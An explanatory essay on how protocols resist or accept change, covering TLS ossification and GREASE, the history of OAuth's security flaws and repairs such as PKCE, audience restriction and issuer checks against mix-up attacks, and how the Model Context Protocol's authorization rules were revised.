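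Some rules in RFC 8701 exist to keep failures visible. A browser shouldn't retry without the meaningless values after a failure, because a successful retry would hide the fault. It should also avoid changing the values' positions on every connection, because a server that fails only when they appear in a certain position would then fail intermittently, and an automatic retry would hide that too.

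GREASE wouldn't have caught the Canon fault, because that library correctly ignored unknown numbers but failed on one it misidentified. Sullivan notes that GREASE targets servers, not middleboxes. It also can't test the old style of version negotiation, in which the client names a single highest version, and that was one more reason to switch to a list of versions.

Thomson and Pauly (2021) generalize from this experience in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*: "Mechanisms that aren't used are the ones that fail most often." They wrote it as RFC 9170 for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's long-term design. One example is a TLS field where a client names the site it wants. The designers allowed for several types of name but only ever defined one, and so much software now assumes that type that nobody expects to add another. Email,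 by contrast, depends on header lines such as "Subject" in every message, and people invent new headers all the time, so mail software has to handle ones it doesn't recognize.

These are selected examples, and one of them is a counterexample. The first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, told software to discard any message with an unfamiliar version number. Developers followed the rule although they had no newer version to test it with, and later versions spread without trouble. A very simple rule may keep working even if it goes unused for a long time. But TLS also had a fairly simple rule, and thousands of servers implemented it incorrectly.

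### Too large to read

The move to post-quantum cryptography, which resists attack by future quantum computers, exposed an assumption that GREASE didn't cover. Some servers expected the client's opening message to fit in one network packet. TLS has always allowed a message to span packets, but for decades the opening one almost never did. The usual post-quantum method adds 1,184 bytes of key material to that message, so it no longer fits. Those servers treated the first packet as the complete message and dropped the connection. The fix is for servers to keep reading until the whole message has arrived.

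Google still turned the method on by default in Chrome in 2024. In late October 2025, Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum key exchange. The intolerant servers inconvenienced browser makers and site owners but didn't stop the change.

### Should software be liberal in what it accepts?

A maxim of internet engineering advises programs to be "conservative" in what they send and "liberal" in what they accept. The earliest version appeared in the 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, which noted that people might interpret the text differently. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), agree that a program must survive bad input and attacks, but they object to a program that receives a faulty message, guesses what the sender meant and carries on.

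Thomson and Schinazi argue that tolerated faults spread. For example, some widely used servers disconnected when a TLS client's opening message ended with an empty extension, which the rules allowed. Client developers worked around this by putting a non-empty extension last. The servers weren't fixed, so every new client had to do the same. Thomson and Schinazi argue that a protocol tends to settle into one of two states. If most programs enforce the rules, a faulty new program fails at once and its developer fixes it. If most programs tolerate faults, new programs have to tolerate them too.

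The TLS servers that closed the connection when offered a new version broke a precise rule in the specification, which requires servers to ignore versions and extensions they don't recognize. Their failure therefore doesn't support the old maxim that implementations should be tolerant in what they accept. The harmful tolerance was in the browsers, which fell back to an older version when a connection failed. This let the faulty servers go on working and gave their owners no reason to update.

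One company can't easily impose strictness alone. If only one browser refuses to load 3% of sites, its users switch to another. RFC 9413 acknowledges that its advice depends on being able to update software, so the advice doesn't work for many printers and other long-lived equipment. The RFC places the most responsibility on developers of early implementations, because later implementations copy how the early ones behave.

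### Does this apply to agent protocols?

For now, MCP is easy to change. The July 2026 release removed its opening handshake and its sessions, a more drastic change than the TLS designers ever attempted in one step. Assistants such as Claude run largely on their makers' servers, so one company can update millions of users at once. MCP servers are updated more slowly, as Wiz's survey of exposed ones showed.

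The new release also avoids some of the mistakes in TLS. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, every request now includes its protocol version, a mismatch produces a specific error, and each server must be able to list the versions it supports. Clients therefore use the version mechanism constantly, as Thomson and Pauly recommend. The release also adds a field for optional extensions, but the changelog includes nothing like GREASE. If servers receive only the same two or three extensions for years, some developers will probably write code that fails on a fourth.

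The middle of the connection is a bigger concern. Companies now sell gateways, programs that sit between agents and MCP servers to direct, record or block requests. Previously a gateway had to open the body of each request to find out what it was for. The July release requires requests sent over the web to state their method and the name of the tool in separate headers. An expense claim would carry something like this:

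```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_claim
```

Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that load balancers and gateways can then route requests without reading the body. Servers can also ask for chosen tool inputs in headers, so a gateway could route expense claims by department.

The headers could reduce ossification. A gateway that needs only two labelled fields has less reason to parse everything else, so the maintainers can change the body without breaking the gateway. But the headers also make each request give the same information twice, as TLS did with its two version numbers. If a gateway approved a request because its header named a harmless tool, but the body named a different one, the check would be worthless. The release defines a "HeaderMismatch" error for requests whose headers and body don't match.

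A gateway's owner may also allow only listed methods. Any method the maintainers add later would then fail until the owner updated the list. Thomson and Pauly describe a similar problem in SIP, a protocol for internet phone calls. Many SIP networks use intermediaries that don't pass on fields they don't know, so new features reach users only after those intermediaries are updated. GREASE can't help where the blocking is deliberate, and a security team may have good reasons to block what it hasn't reviewed.

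RFC 9170 recommends encryption to keep intermediaries from interfering. QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, encrypts most of what a middlebox could otherwise read. Encryption doesn't solve the problem when a company deliberately installs a gateway and lets it into the connection. The nearest precedent is the TLS inspection devices that copied random values. Those devices also belonged to the companies whose traffic they broke. Chrome planned to end the opt-out almost three years after Benjamin's report to Cisco.

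## How did OAuth's security flaws arise, and how were they repaired?

Whereas TLS was hard to change because equipment rejected anything new, OAuth's problem was that its main version, OAuth 2.0, left many security decisions to whoever built each system. Since 2012, engineers have narrowed those choices, mostly by adding checks that the original exchange lacked.

### One exchange, step by step

*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) defines four parties to an OAuth exchange. The "resource owner" is usually the user, the "client" is the application that requests access, the "resource server" holds the data, and the "authorization server" issues access tokens. An MCP client acts as the OAuth client when it connects to a protected server, but OAuth's term covers any program that requests access, so "application" is clearer here.

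In the expense example, the employee is the resource owner, the assistant is the application, and the expense company runs both servers. The assistant first registers with the authorization server. It gets an identifier, which isn't secret, and registers a redirect address, the web address to which the employee's browser should return. The usual exchange then goes like this:

1. The assistant sends the employee's browser to the authorization server. The link contains the assistant's identifier, its redirect address and the permissions it wants, such as filing claims.
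2. The authorization server logs the employee in and shows a consent screen.
3. If the employee agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the redirect address with an authorization code, a short-lived string, added to the link.
4. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorization server, without going through the browser. If the assistant has a secret of its own, it sends that too.
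5. The authorization server checks the code and returns an access token.
6. The assistant attaches the token to each request, and the expense service checks it before answering.

In step 3, the authorization server sends a code rather than the token because anything in a web address can end up in the browser's history or leak to other sites. Hardt and colleagues note that the code keeps the token out of the browser and lets the authorization server check which application is asking.

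Each step in an OAuth exchange depends on an earlier one. Most of OAuth's flaws resemble the TLS renegotiation flaw because two steps appeared to belong to the same exchange, but no party checked that they did.

### The flaw in the first version

A group of web developers wrote OAuth 1.0 in 2007, outside any standards body. An application using it got a temporary "request token" from the provider that held the user's data. It then sent the user to the provider to approve the token, and exchanged the approved token for an access token.

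OAuth did not check that the person who approved a request token was the person who had started the exchange. An attacker could start an exchange at a legitimate application and get somebody else to follow the approval link. According to the official advisory, reproduced by CGISecurity (2009), the victim saw the provider's real approval page naming the legitimate application and could not detect the attack. After the victim approved, the attacker used the saved request token to finish the exchange and reach the victim's data through the application. The attack is called session fixation because the attacker sets up the session before the victim joins it.

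The advisory came out on 23 April 2009, and the web developer Willison (2009) called the flaw "a show-stopper" the same day. Twitter had already switched OAuth off temporarily, and its blog reported that Yahoo and others had done the same, according to Liquidmatrix Security Digest. Yahoo's and Google's own older systems didn't have the flaw because they had no request token for an attacker to prepare. While planning their own update, Apache developers noted that many providers had cut the life of request tokens to a few minutes as a stopgap. This left attackers less time but didn't remove the flaw.

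Revision 1.0a, released that June, repaired the flaw with two changes. The application had to declare its return address when it asked for the request token, so an attacker could no longer alter the address in the approval link. After the user approved, the provider also sent a random "verifier" back through that user's browser, and the application had to present it to get an access token. An attacker who held only the request token could no longer finish the exchange. The application still had to check that the returning browser was the one it had sent to the provider, or the victim's browser could deliver the verifier to the attacker's session.

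Every provider and library needed new code. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, shipped a repaired library for the Perl programming language in October 2009, according to the security notice *perl-net-oauth* (2009). More than seven years after the original advisory, the developers of the login product SimpleSAMLphp reported the same flaw in their OAuth module in *Session fixation attack against the OAuth Request Token approval flow* (2016).

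### From protocol to framework

OAuth 1.0 required an application to sign each request with two secrets, one for the application and one for the token. Anyone who intercepted a request could see the token but couldn't sign a new request without the secrets. Many developers complained that they couldn't get the signatures to match.

The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in October 2012 as RFC 6749, with a companion, RFC 6750, on bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Protocol* (Jones and Recordon, 2012), a draft of that companion, defines a bearer token as one that any party who has it can use without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. The application no longer signs anything, and the token's safety depends on TLS in transit and careful storage at each end.

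RFC 6749 describes four ways to get a token, called grants, one of which is the authorization code exchange. The implicit grant skips the code and returns the token through the browser, which suited applications that ran entirely in a web page. In the password grant, the user types their password into the application, although OAuth was meant to make that unnecessary. The client credentials grant is for applications that act on their own behalf, with no user involved.

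The working group renamed OAuth 2.0 a "framework" and left much of it to later specifications. The programming blog Insane Coding (2013) pointed to the RFC's warning that the framework on its own was "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations", and added that OAuth might be secure on one website and have many security holes on another.

### The editor who left

Eran Hammer had led the OAuth effort for more than five years and was the lead author and editor of version 2.0. In June 2012, when the document was almost finished, Hammer resigned and withdrew from the list of authors. Hammer explained why in a July blog post, *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell* (saved by Strubbl, 2017).

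Hammer's first technical objection was that applications no longer had to prove their identity with each request, so nothing tied a token to the application that had received it. The second was that OAuth 2.0 dropped signatures and relied on TLS alone. *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*, a rebuttal on a developer's blog, lists some practical risks that Hammer had raised earlier. For example, programmers sometimes turn off certificate checks to silence an error message, or type "http" where they meant "https". Such a slip exposes one message if the request is signed, but with a bearer token it gives an eavesdropper access to the account until the token expires.

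Hammer also objected that the group had left too many choices open. It hadn't agreed on a required token type, a required way for applications to prove who they were, or whether tokens had to expire. As a result, Hammer wrote, "pretty much anything can be called OAuth 2.0 compliant". Facebook was still using a draft from a year and a half earlier and had no reason to update, because software written for its version was unlikely to work with any other provider.

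Hammer blamed a conflict between web developers, who wanted a simple protocol, and large companies, which wanted a framework that fitted their existing systems. Most of the web developers left after the first year, and the group settled later disputes by making both sides' preferences optional.

Defenders accepted many of these facts but drew a different conclusion. A security consultant writing on IBM Community (2012) argued that OAuth 2.0 was good if developers got "a few things right", including encrypted connections, safe storage and unguessable tokens. The consultant said customers needed the same kind of advice about TLS and every other web security technology, and predicted that standard recipes would emerge. The consultant added that any service could still require the application's own credentials along with the token. Forrester's *Identity Protocol Gut Check*, by an analyst who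 had long been optimistic about OAuth, attributed the dispute to mismatched goals.

Google already required OAuth 2.0 for a large share of its programming interfaces, and its security staff accepted bearer tokens. But Google could write its own libraries and had specialists to check them. Hammer had conceded that a developer who understood web security deeply would probably build something safe, but he worried about everyone else. So the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a standard should be safe when an average developer implements it.

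Hammer advised developers who weren't security experts to stay with version 1.0 or copy a provider they trusted, and suggested Facebook's documentation as a starting point. Dark Reading's *The Road to Hell Is Authenticated by Facebook* reported that in early 2013 Egor Homakov, a security researcher, found a way to obtain credentials for any application that a user had authorised on Facebook. The attack also used a bug in Chrome, so OAuth was only part of the cause.

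### Stolen codes

The first of three important repairs dealt with theft of the authorization code, which was easiest on phones. A company can't hide a secret inside a phone app, because any user can take the app apart and read it. The app has no secret to send in step 4, so the authorization server will accept the code from anyone. Some phone apps also receive their codes through a private address such as "com.example.app:/callback". Many operating systems don't stop a second app from claiming the same address, so a malicious app could catch the code and redeem it.

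PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange, lets the application prove that it started the exchange. The IETF published it in 2015 as RFC 7636. It adds four actions:

1. The application makes up a long random string, called the code verifier, and keeps it.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the verifier, called the code challenge, and sends this with its first request.
3. The authorization server stores the challenge alongside the code that it issues.
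4. The application sends the verifier with the code. The server calculates the fingerprint again and issues a token only if the result matches the stored challenge.

```
code_challenge = BASE64URL( SHA-256( code_verifier ) )
```

The SHA-256 function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and BASE64URL only rewrites the result in characters that are safe in a web address. So a thief who steals both the code and the challenge still can't work out the verifier.

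PKCE turned out to help websites too, even though they can keep secrets. An attacker who has stolen a victim's code can start a session at the legitimate website and insert the code there. Without PKCE, the website redeems the code with its own secret and shows the attacker the victim's data. With PKCE, the website sends the verifier from the attacker's session, which doesn't match the challenge stored with the victim's code. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends PKCE for applications with secrets and requires it for those without.

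The repair also had weaknesses. One permitted version, called "plain", used the verifier itself as the challenge, so it gave no protection against anyone who could read the first request. An attacker could also remove the challenge from the first request. A server that treated PKCE as optional would then issue an unprotected code and ignore the verifier. To prevent this downgrade, Lodderstedt and colleagues require servers to reject a verifier if the first request had no challenge.

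### Tokens that worked in the wrong place

PKCE protects the code but not the token that the application gets in exchange for it. One authorization server may issue tokens for many services. Suppose an employer uses one for its expense system and an experimental lunch-menu service, and both accept any token from that server. Anyone who runs or breaks into the lunch-menu service can take the tokens that employees' assistants send there and use them to file expense claims.

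The repair is to name the token's audience, the service it is meant for. RFC 8707, from 2020, gives applications a standard way to ask for this. The application adds a field called "resource" to its request:

```
resource=https://expenses.example
```

The authorization server can then record the address in the token, and each service compares the recorded audience with its own. The lunch-menu service would refuse a token for the expense service, and vice versa. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that tokens SHOULD have a restricted audience, and that a service MUST refuse a request whose token was meant for another service. They want services to check this on every request. The protection depends on the receiving service making the check, because the application can't verify that it does.

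Audience restriction doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen expense token at the expense service. Preventing that requires a "sender-constrained" token, which works only for a party that proves it holds a particular secret key. Hardt and colleagues recommend two methods for this, both of which restore a property whose loss Hammer complained about in 2012. The standard requires neither, so an ordinary bearer token still complies.

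### The mix-up attack

In a mix-up attack, an application mistakes one authorization server's response for another's. The attack affects applications that use several authorization servers, at least one of which an attacker controls. Researchers described it in 2016, and one group did so as part of a formal analysis of OAuth.

Suppose the employee's assistant already has an identifier at the expense company's server, login.expenses.example. The employee then connects it to a receipt-scanning service that an attacker runs, with its own authorization server at login.receipts.example. The assistant uses the same redirect address for both and has no secret of its own. Lauber, in *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*, a talk by a Microsoft product manager, goes through a similar case:

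1. The assistant records that it is waiting for an answer from login.receipts.example and sends the browser there.
2. The attacker's server passes the browser on to login.expenses.example, with the assistant's identifier in the link.
3. The employee sees a genuine consent screen for the expense account, naming the assistant, and agrees.
4. The expense server sends the browser back to the assistant with a code.
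5. The assistant has recorded that the answer should come from login.receipts.example, so it sends the code to the attacker's server.
6. The attacker redeems the code at the expense server and gets a token for the employee's expense account.

PKCE doesn't prevent this attack. The attacker's server can copy the assistant's challenge into the link in step 2, and the assistant then sends that server the matching verifier in step 5. Audience restriction doesn't prevent it either, because the attacker uses the token at the service it was issued for.

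RFC 9207, which Karsten Meyer zu Selhausen and Daniel Fett wrote in 2022, makes the authorization server put its own name in its answer. The name, called the issuer, is a web address, and it arrives with the code in a field called "iss". The application compares it with the issuer that it recorded at the start. In the example, the comparison takes place between steps 4 and 5:

```
issuer recorded in step 1:   https://login.receipts.example
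issuer received in step 4:   https://login.expenses.example
result:                      no match, so stop and send the code to nobody
```

The attacker can't easily alter the name, because the answer goes from the expense server to the assistant through the employee's browser. The application has to compare issuer names and send the code to the address that belongs to that issuer. Hardt and colleagues warn that remembering where it sent the browser isn't enough, because an attacker could list the honest server's login page as its own and falsify only the address for redeeming codes.

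An older defence gives each authorization server its own redirect address. In the example, the code would arrive at the expense server's address while the assistant was expecting it at the receipt service's. Application developers can do this without any change to the servers. But Hardt and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to register a new application at the honest server, using the redirect address reserved for the attacker's server. They advise using this defence only when no other is available.

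Members of the OAuth working group disagreed about which defence to require. Supporters of the issuer check argued that it puts the work on developers of authorization servers, who tend to be specialists, while separate addresses put it on application developers, who mostly aren't. On the other side were people, including Kaixuan Luo, who had studied platforms that link hundreds or thousands of services. Such a platform can protect all its connections at once with separate addresses, whereas many of the servers it connects to may never add the issuer field. Luo objected that an issuer requirement alone was not enough, according to the IETF's *OAuth WG Meeting Minutes* (2026) for March. The September 2026 draft of OAuth 2.1 requires servers to send the issuer and lets applications choose either defence.

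### From advice to rules

*OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (RFC 6819; Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2013) was the first large collection of security advice. It came out three months after OAuth 2.0 and was informational, meaning that it added no requirements to the standard. Hammer had already criticised a draft, arguing that there was no actual protocol to analyse.

RFC 9700 followed in January 2025, after its draft had reached revision 29, according to the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (2025) page. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that new advice was needed because attackers were still exploiting weaknesses that RFC 6819 had covered, banks, health services and governments had begun to use OAuth, and browser changes had undermined the implicit grant. The original designers had also assumed that developers would know the relevant servers' addresses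 in advance, but many applications now connected to servers their developers had never heard of, which made the mix-up attack a practical danger.

The new document applies to existing OAuth systems, and Lodderstedt and colleagues concede that following it may stop some of them from working together. OAuth 2.1 goes further by building most of the advice into the main standard.

| Feature | RFC 6749 (2012) | RFC 9700 (2025) | OAuth 2.1 draft (September 2026) |
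|---|---|---|---|
| PKCE | Did not exist | Required for applications without a secret, recommended for others | Required by default; "plain" removed |
| Redirect address | Exact match only if the application registered the full address | Exact match, with an exception for port numbers on the user's own device | Same as RFC 9700 |
| Implicit grant | Offered | SHOULD NOT use | Removed |
| Password grant | Offered | MUST NOT use | Removed |
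| Mix-up defence | None | Required for applications that use several servers | Same, and servers must send the issuer |

Progress on OAuth 2.1 has been slow. The working group's first version of *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2020) appeared in July 2020. In March 2025, the editors hoped to begin the final call for comments before July, according to slides from an IETF meeting. In May 2026, the IETF (2026) circulated a draft charter that gave December 2026 as the date for sending the document to the steering group and listed authorization for automated agents among the working group's next tasks.

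The sixteenth revision of OAuth 2.1, dated 3 September 2026, was still a working-group draft, with a note in place of its section on browser-based applications. In 2012 Hammer had hoped that somebody would write a ten-page version for ordinary websites, "A 2.1 that's really 1.5". The September draft had 103 pages and left some matters, such as how an application registers, partly to optional extensions.

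Researchers have continued to find flaws. In December 2025, less than a year after RFC 9700 was published, Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2025) began to revise it in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*. One flaw involves the signed statement with which an application proves its identity to an authorization server. Many standards let the application name the honest server's token address as the statement's audience, or intended recipient, even when it sends the statement elsewhere. According to the IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026), an attacker who receives such a statement can impersonate the application and obtain access tokens.

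### What developers actually built

In 2022, Pieter Philippaerts, Davy Preuveneers and Wouter Joosen of the Belgian university KU Leuven presented OAuch, a tool that tests how well an authorization server follows the OAuth documents by sending it correct and incorrect requests and checking its answers. They ran it on 100 public providers. On average, a provider failed to implement about a third of the security rules that applied to it, including a fifth of the mandatory ones. The researchers then compared the failures with the published OAuth threat model and found that 97 of the providers had no protection against at least one threat.

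These figures don't mean that attackers could break into 97 providers, because some of the threats need unusual conditions and some rules were probably newer than the servers. The tool also couldn't test the applications and services that used the tokens, which have to make other checks. The failures on mandatory rules are more worrying because the options that OAuth 2.0 offers can't explain them.

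In a 2025 paper for the USENIX Security conference, Luo and colleagues examined a newer kind of application, the integration platform, which lets users connect accounts at many companies and automate work between them. Each platform is a single OAuth application that deals with many authorization servers, and outside developers can often add their own. Of 18 popular platforms, 11 were vulnerable to a form of the mix-up attack, in which one malicious connector could give its owner access to a user's account at another company. Another five were vulnerable to a related attack that used forged requests. Microsoft repaired its Power Platform by moving connectors to separate redirect addresses, which required customers to update their registrations.

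The sample was a small set of well-known products, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. But these were large companies with security staff, and researchers had described the attack nine years earlier. The platforms also resemble an AI assistant that connects to whatever services its user chooses. Lauber argues that MCP increases the risk because it often isn't known in advance which clients will connect to which authorization servers.

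### Was flexibility the cause?

Hammer's explanation that flexibility caused the flaws fits the implicit and password grants best. The working group offered both to suit particular kinds of application, and the IETF later told people to stop using them. The explanation also fits bearer tokens, since the availability of stronger tokens did little for developers who chose the simplest option.

The explanation doesn't fit the 2009 flaw, because OAuth 1.0 had one exchange and mandatory signatures but didn't check that the same person had started and approved a request. A stricter OAuth 2.0 would probably have had similar gaps, though engineers would have had fewer variations to consider when repairing them. Providers also broke mandatory rules in the OAuch tests, which suggests that strict wording isn't enough without testing.

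OAuth 2.0 was widely adopted, as defenders of its design can point out, but it is hard to show that its flexibility was the reason. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that it became the standard way to protect programming interfaces and the basis for logging in to one site with an account from another. That success gave companies a reason to fund a decade of repairs. Hammer predicted that OAuth 2.0 would spread widely for lack of alternatives. Developers who wanted access to Google's or Facebook's users had to accept whatever those companies required, so a stricter standard with the same backers might have spread just as far.

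RFC 6749 requires an authorization server to ignore fields that it doesn't recognise in the user's authorization request. An application can send a PKCE challenge to an old server and still get its token, so PKCE could spread without the broken connections that delayed TLS 1.3. But the application may not learn that the server ignored the challenge. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore require servers to provide a way to detect whether they support PKCE, much as the TLS renegotiation repair made servers show that they had updated.

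OAuth was easier to repair because it allowed new fields, but less safe because it let developers leave out checks. The working group could have allowed new fields without making those checks optional. OAuth 2.1 moves in that direction by keeping the rule about unrecognised fields and removing several of the weaker options. However, developers can still choose ordinary bearer tokens, and publishing the new text will not update servers that already ignore the old rules.

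## How did MCP get its authorization rules, and what did it relearn from OAuth?

MCP adopted OAuth on 26 March 2025, two months after the IETF published RFC 9700, its main collection of OAuth security advice. So MCP's designers had a list of known faults to work from. They dealt with some immediately and others within three months. The IETF had standardised a check against the mix-up attack in 2022, but MCP didn't add one until July 2026.

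### A local tool goes online

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authorization framework. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to MCP's origins as a tool for connecting programs on one computer. In that setup, called STDIO (standard input/output), the host starts the server and exchanges messages with it directly. Strangers can't reach the server over a network, so a login seems unnecessary.

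The first version also allowed servers on the web, where anyone who finds the address can connect, but left developers to devise their own logins. The March 2025 version added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists first among the major changes.

The software engineer Kenton Varda, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that the program around an AI model should handle access tokens and never reveal them to the model. MCP makes this practical because every server that follows its authorization framework handles logins in the same way. Without a shared login method, an agent could perhaps read a service's documentation and write its own login code, but then the model would see the token.

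### The March 2025 rules

The first Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization rules required every client to use PKCE, which protects against stolen authorization codes. They also required encrypted connections and banned putting tokens in URLs. Because the rules built on the OAuth 2.1 draft, MCP never offered the implicit and password grants that the OAuth working group was trying to retire.

But the rules didn't require a token to name the service it was for, and they didn't mention the mix-up attack. The way clients found the authorization server also caused trouble. A client took the MCP server's address, dropped everything after the domain name, and looked for a description of the authorization server there:

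```
MCP server:             https://expenses.example/v1/mcp
client looks here:      https://expenses.example/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server
if it finds nothing:    https://expenses.example/authorize
                        https://expenses.example/token
                        https://expenses.example/register
```

The specification allowed the authorization server to be a separate service, but clients using this lookup searched for it on the MCP server's own domain. In practice, a developer offering a single expense tool also had to run an authorization server, or at least something that looked like one.

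### One client, many strangers

OAuth's designers assumed that developers would know in advance which services their applications would use, but in MCP the user chooses the server, often by pasting its address into an assistant that has never connected to it. Aaron Parecki, who directs identity standards at the login company Okta and edits documents for the IETF's OAuth working group, compares this to email, where Mozilla can't register its Thunderbird mail program with every mail server.

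MCP makes old OAuth faults more likely. The client gets the address where it sends the user from the server it is connecting to, and that server may be malicious. The client also has to identify itself to an authorization server that has no record of it. In older company systems, an administrator registers each application beforehand, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that took over MCP from Anthropic in 2025.

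An assistant connected to twenty companies also has more chances to confuse one service with another. In their May 2026 release-candidate post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers gave this as a reason mix-up attacks are more common in MCP than elsewhere.

### Separating two roles

Parecki (2025) published the main criticism of the March rules, *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, eight days after they came out. Parecki objected that the rules combined two OAuth roles, the authorization server and the resource server (here, the MCP server). Some developers had complained that running both was too much work, and Parecki answered that separating them required very little change to the specification.

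Parecki proposed that each MCP server publish a small file that names its authorization server. The file format, called Protected Resource Metadata, was nearly ready as an IETF standard. For the expense server it might look like this:

```
{
  "resource": "https://expenses.example/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.expenses.example"]
}
```

A client that connects without a token gets an error containing the file's address. It reads the file, fetches the authorization server's description, and sends the user there to log in. The expense company can now use a commercial login service, and the MCP server only has to check tokens.

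Parecki also wanted each token to work only at the MCP server, not at the company's general API. PayPal had already built something close to this. Its MCP server had its own authorization addresses, which sent users to PayPal's normal login page and then issued separate tokens.

Den Delimarsky, an engineer who later helped manage MCP's releases, credited Parecki's post in a den.dev article, *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*. Delimarsky had run into the same problems while trying to connect MCP to existing login systems and argued that most developers are not security experts and shouldn't have to write an OAuth provider. On 7 April 2025, Delimarsky opened a public proposal on GitHub under the user name localden, warning that people who had already built on the March rules might need to change their code.

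By late April, according to den.dev's *The New MCP Authorization Specification*, Anthropic and its collaborators had published a rewritten draft that separated the two roles. People from Microsoft, Okta and several smaller login companies had worked on it. The change took effect in the version of 18 June 2025, eleven weeks after the first criticism. That day, Parecki (2025) thanked nine contributors for making the rules fit existing OAuth systems.

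### A field that authorization servers can ignore

The June version also required each token to name its audience. Reviewers of Delimarsky's proposal had argued about whether MCP could enforce this. One asked why MCP should require the "resource" field, which clients use to request such a token, when OAuth 2.1 made it optional and many authorization servers ignored it.

In localden (2025), *Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers*, Delimarsky answered with an example. Suppose a user connects an assistant to Google and to an unofficial Spotify server run by an attacker. The Spotify server tells the assistant that it requires a Google login with permission to read files. If the assistant complies, it gets a Google token and sends it to the attacker's server. If the assistant has to name the Spotify server when it requests the token, Google can see that the token is meant for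 that server and refuse to issue it.

Another reviewer pointed out that this works only if Google reads the field. An authorization server that doesn't support the field will usually ignore it and issue the token anyway, and RFC 8707, the standard that defines it, gives clients no way to check for support in advance. The reviewer suggested a stricter default: clients would accept only authorization servers on the MCP server's own domain unless somebody approved an exception. Others objected that this would exclude every company that uses an outside login provider, the arrangement the proposal was meant to support.

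The maintainers required clients to send the `resource` field whether or not the authorization server supports it, and required MCP servers to refuse tokens meant for anyone else. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* acknowledges that binding a token to one MCP server depends on the authorization server's support. Without that support, a strict MCP server has to confirm in some other way that the token is meant for it, or reject the user. If a server skips the check and accepts the token, the connection still appears to work.

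PKCE doesn't have this weakness, because authorization servers can advertise support for it. MCP clients must check for that advertisement and stop if it's missing.

### Servers in the middle

Many MCP servers connect to another company's service. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in depth, 81 sent users to another platform to authorize access. These servers have two OAuth roles. They check tokens from the assistant, and they act as a client of the other company's service.

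Suppose a small firm runs a connector between the employee's assistant and the calendar company. The easiest design is for the connector to accept a calendar-company token from the assistant and attach it to its own requests. MCP calls this token passthrough. Such a connector will also accept a token issued to another application, perhaps a stolen one, and the calendar company can't easily tell which program is behind a request.

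The March 2025 rules only told servers to consider the security implications of chaining tokens. The current rules ban token passthrough, so the connector must get its own token from the calendar company and keep it separate from the one the assistant uses.

Some engineers in large companies think the ban ignores how their systems work. peteski22 (2025), on a personal blog, describes networks where one central system obtains tokens and hands them to internal services, which often can't reach an outside login provider. According to the post, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's enterprise identity systems follow this pattern. This is a fair description of a network that one company entirely controls. But the risk is greatest when a stranger runs the connector, and the protocol has the same rule for both situations.

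The other danger is the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The connector usually uses one fixed identifier with the calendar company for every assistant. Once the employee has approved the connector, the calendar company may remember the approval and skip its consent screen next time. If the connector lets any application register with it, an attacker can register one and get the employee to follow a link. The calendar company then recognises the connector and skips the consent screen, and the attacker's application receives access that the employee never agreed to give it.

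The calendar company can't prevent this because it sees only the connector. MCP therefore requires a connector with a fixed identifier to get the user's consent for each newly registered application before forwarding them to the other company.

### Identifying the client

Open registration caused other problems too. In Dynamic Client Registration, an application sends its name and redirect address to an authorization server and gets back an identifier, with no human involved. The March 2025 rules recommended it because nobody could register an assistant by hand with every server. Varda said almost nobody had implemented it before MCP.

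Parecki warned in April 2025 that most commercial services would refuse to offer dynamic client registration on their main systems. The registration address has to be open to the public, and it leaves no record of who developed the application. Google, by contrast, makes developers sign up first. Parecki pointed to the social network Bluesky, which let an application use a web address as its identifier, and was drafting an IETF document to standardise that approach.

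The version of 25 November 2025 made this the recommended method and reduced dynamic registration to an option, as the Model Context Protocol authorization page for that version shows. The method is called Client ID Metadata Documents:

1. The assistant's maker publishes a file at an address such as https://assistant.example/client.json. The file contains the assistant's name and its permitted redirect addresses.
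2. The assistant gives that web address as its identifier when it sends a user to log in.
3. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that the redirect address in the request is on the list.

Anyone can register under a well-known assistant's name, but only its maker can publish a file on the maker's domain. The protection is weaker for programs on a user's computer, which receive their codes at a local address called "localhost". A malicious program on the same computer could point to the genuine assistant's file and wait for the code at the same kind of address. According to the MCP rules, the file alone can't prevent this. The rules call for authorization servers to show the user where the code will go, and suggest an extra warning if every listed address is local.

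The November version also supported incremental consent. The assistant can start with permission to read expense claims, and if the employee later asks it to file one, the server refuses and names the missing permission:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="claims:write"
```

The assistant then asks the employee for that permission. This limits what a thief could do with a token stolen before the employee grants it, but it also means more consent screens.

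Parecki's April 2025 post pointed out that each AI tool would need access to each of a company's applications, with a consent screen for every pair, and that an administrator should decide about company data anyway. In May, Parecki (2025), in *Enterprise-Ready MCP*, agreed with complaints that MCP wasn't ready for large companies, which expect to manage access to every product through one company login. The June version of MCP didn't satisfy the critics. *MCP Authorization is a Non-Starter for Enterprise*, from the software vendor Solo.io, said it still had serious problems for enterprise adoption.

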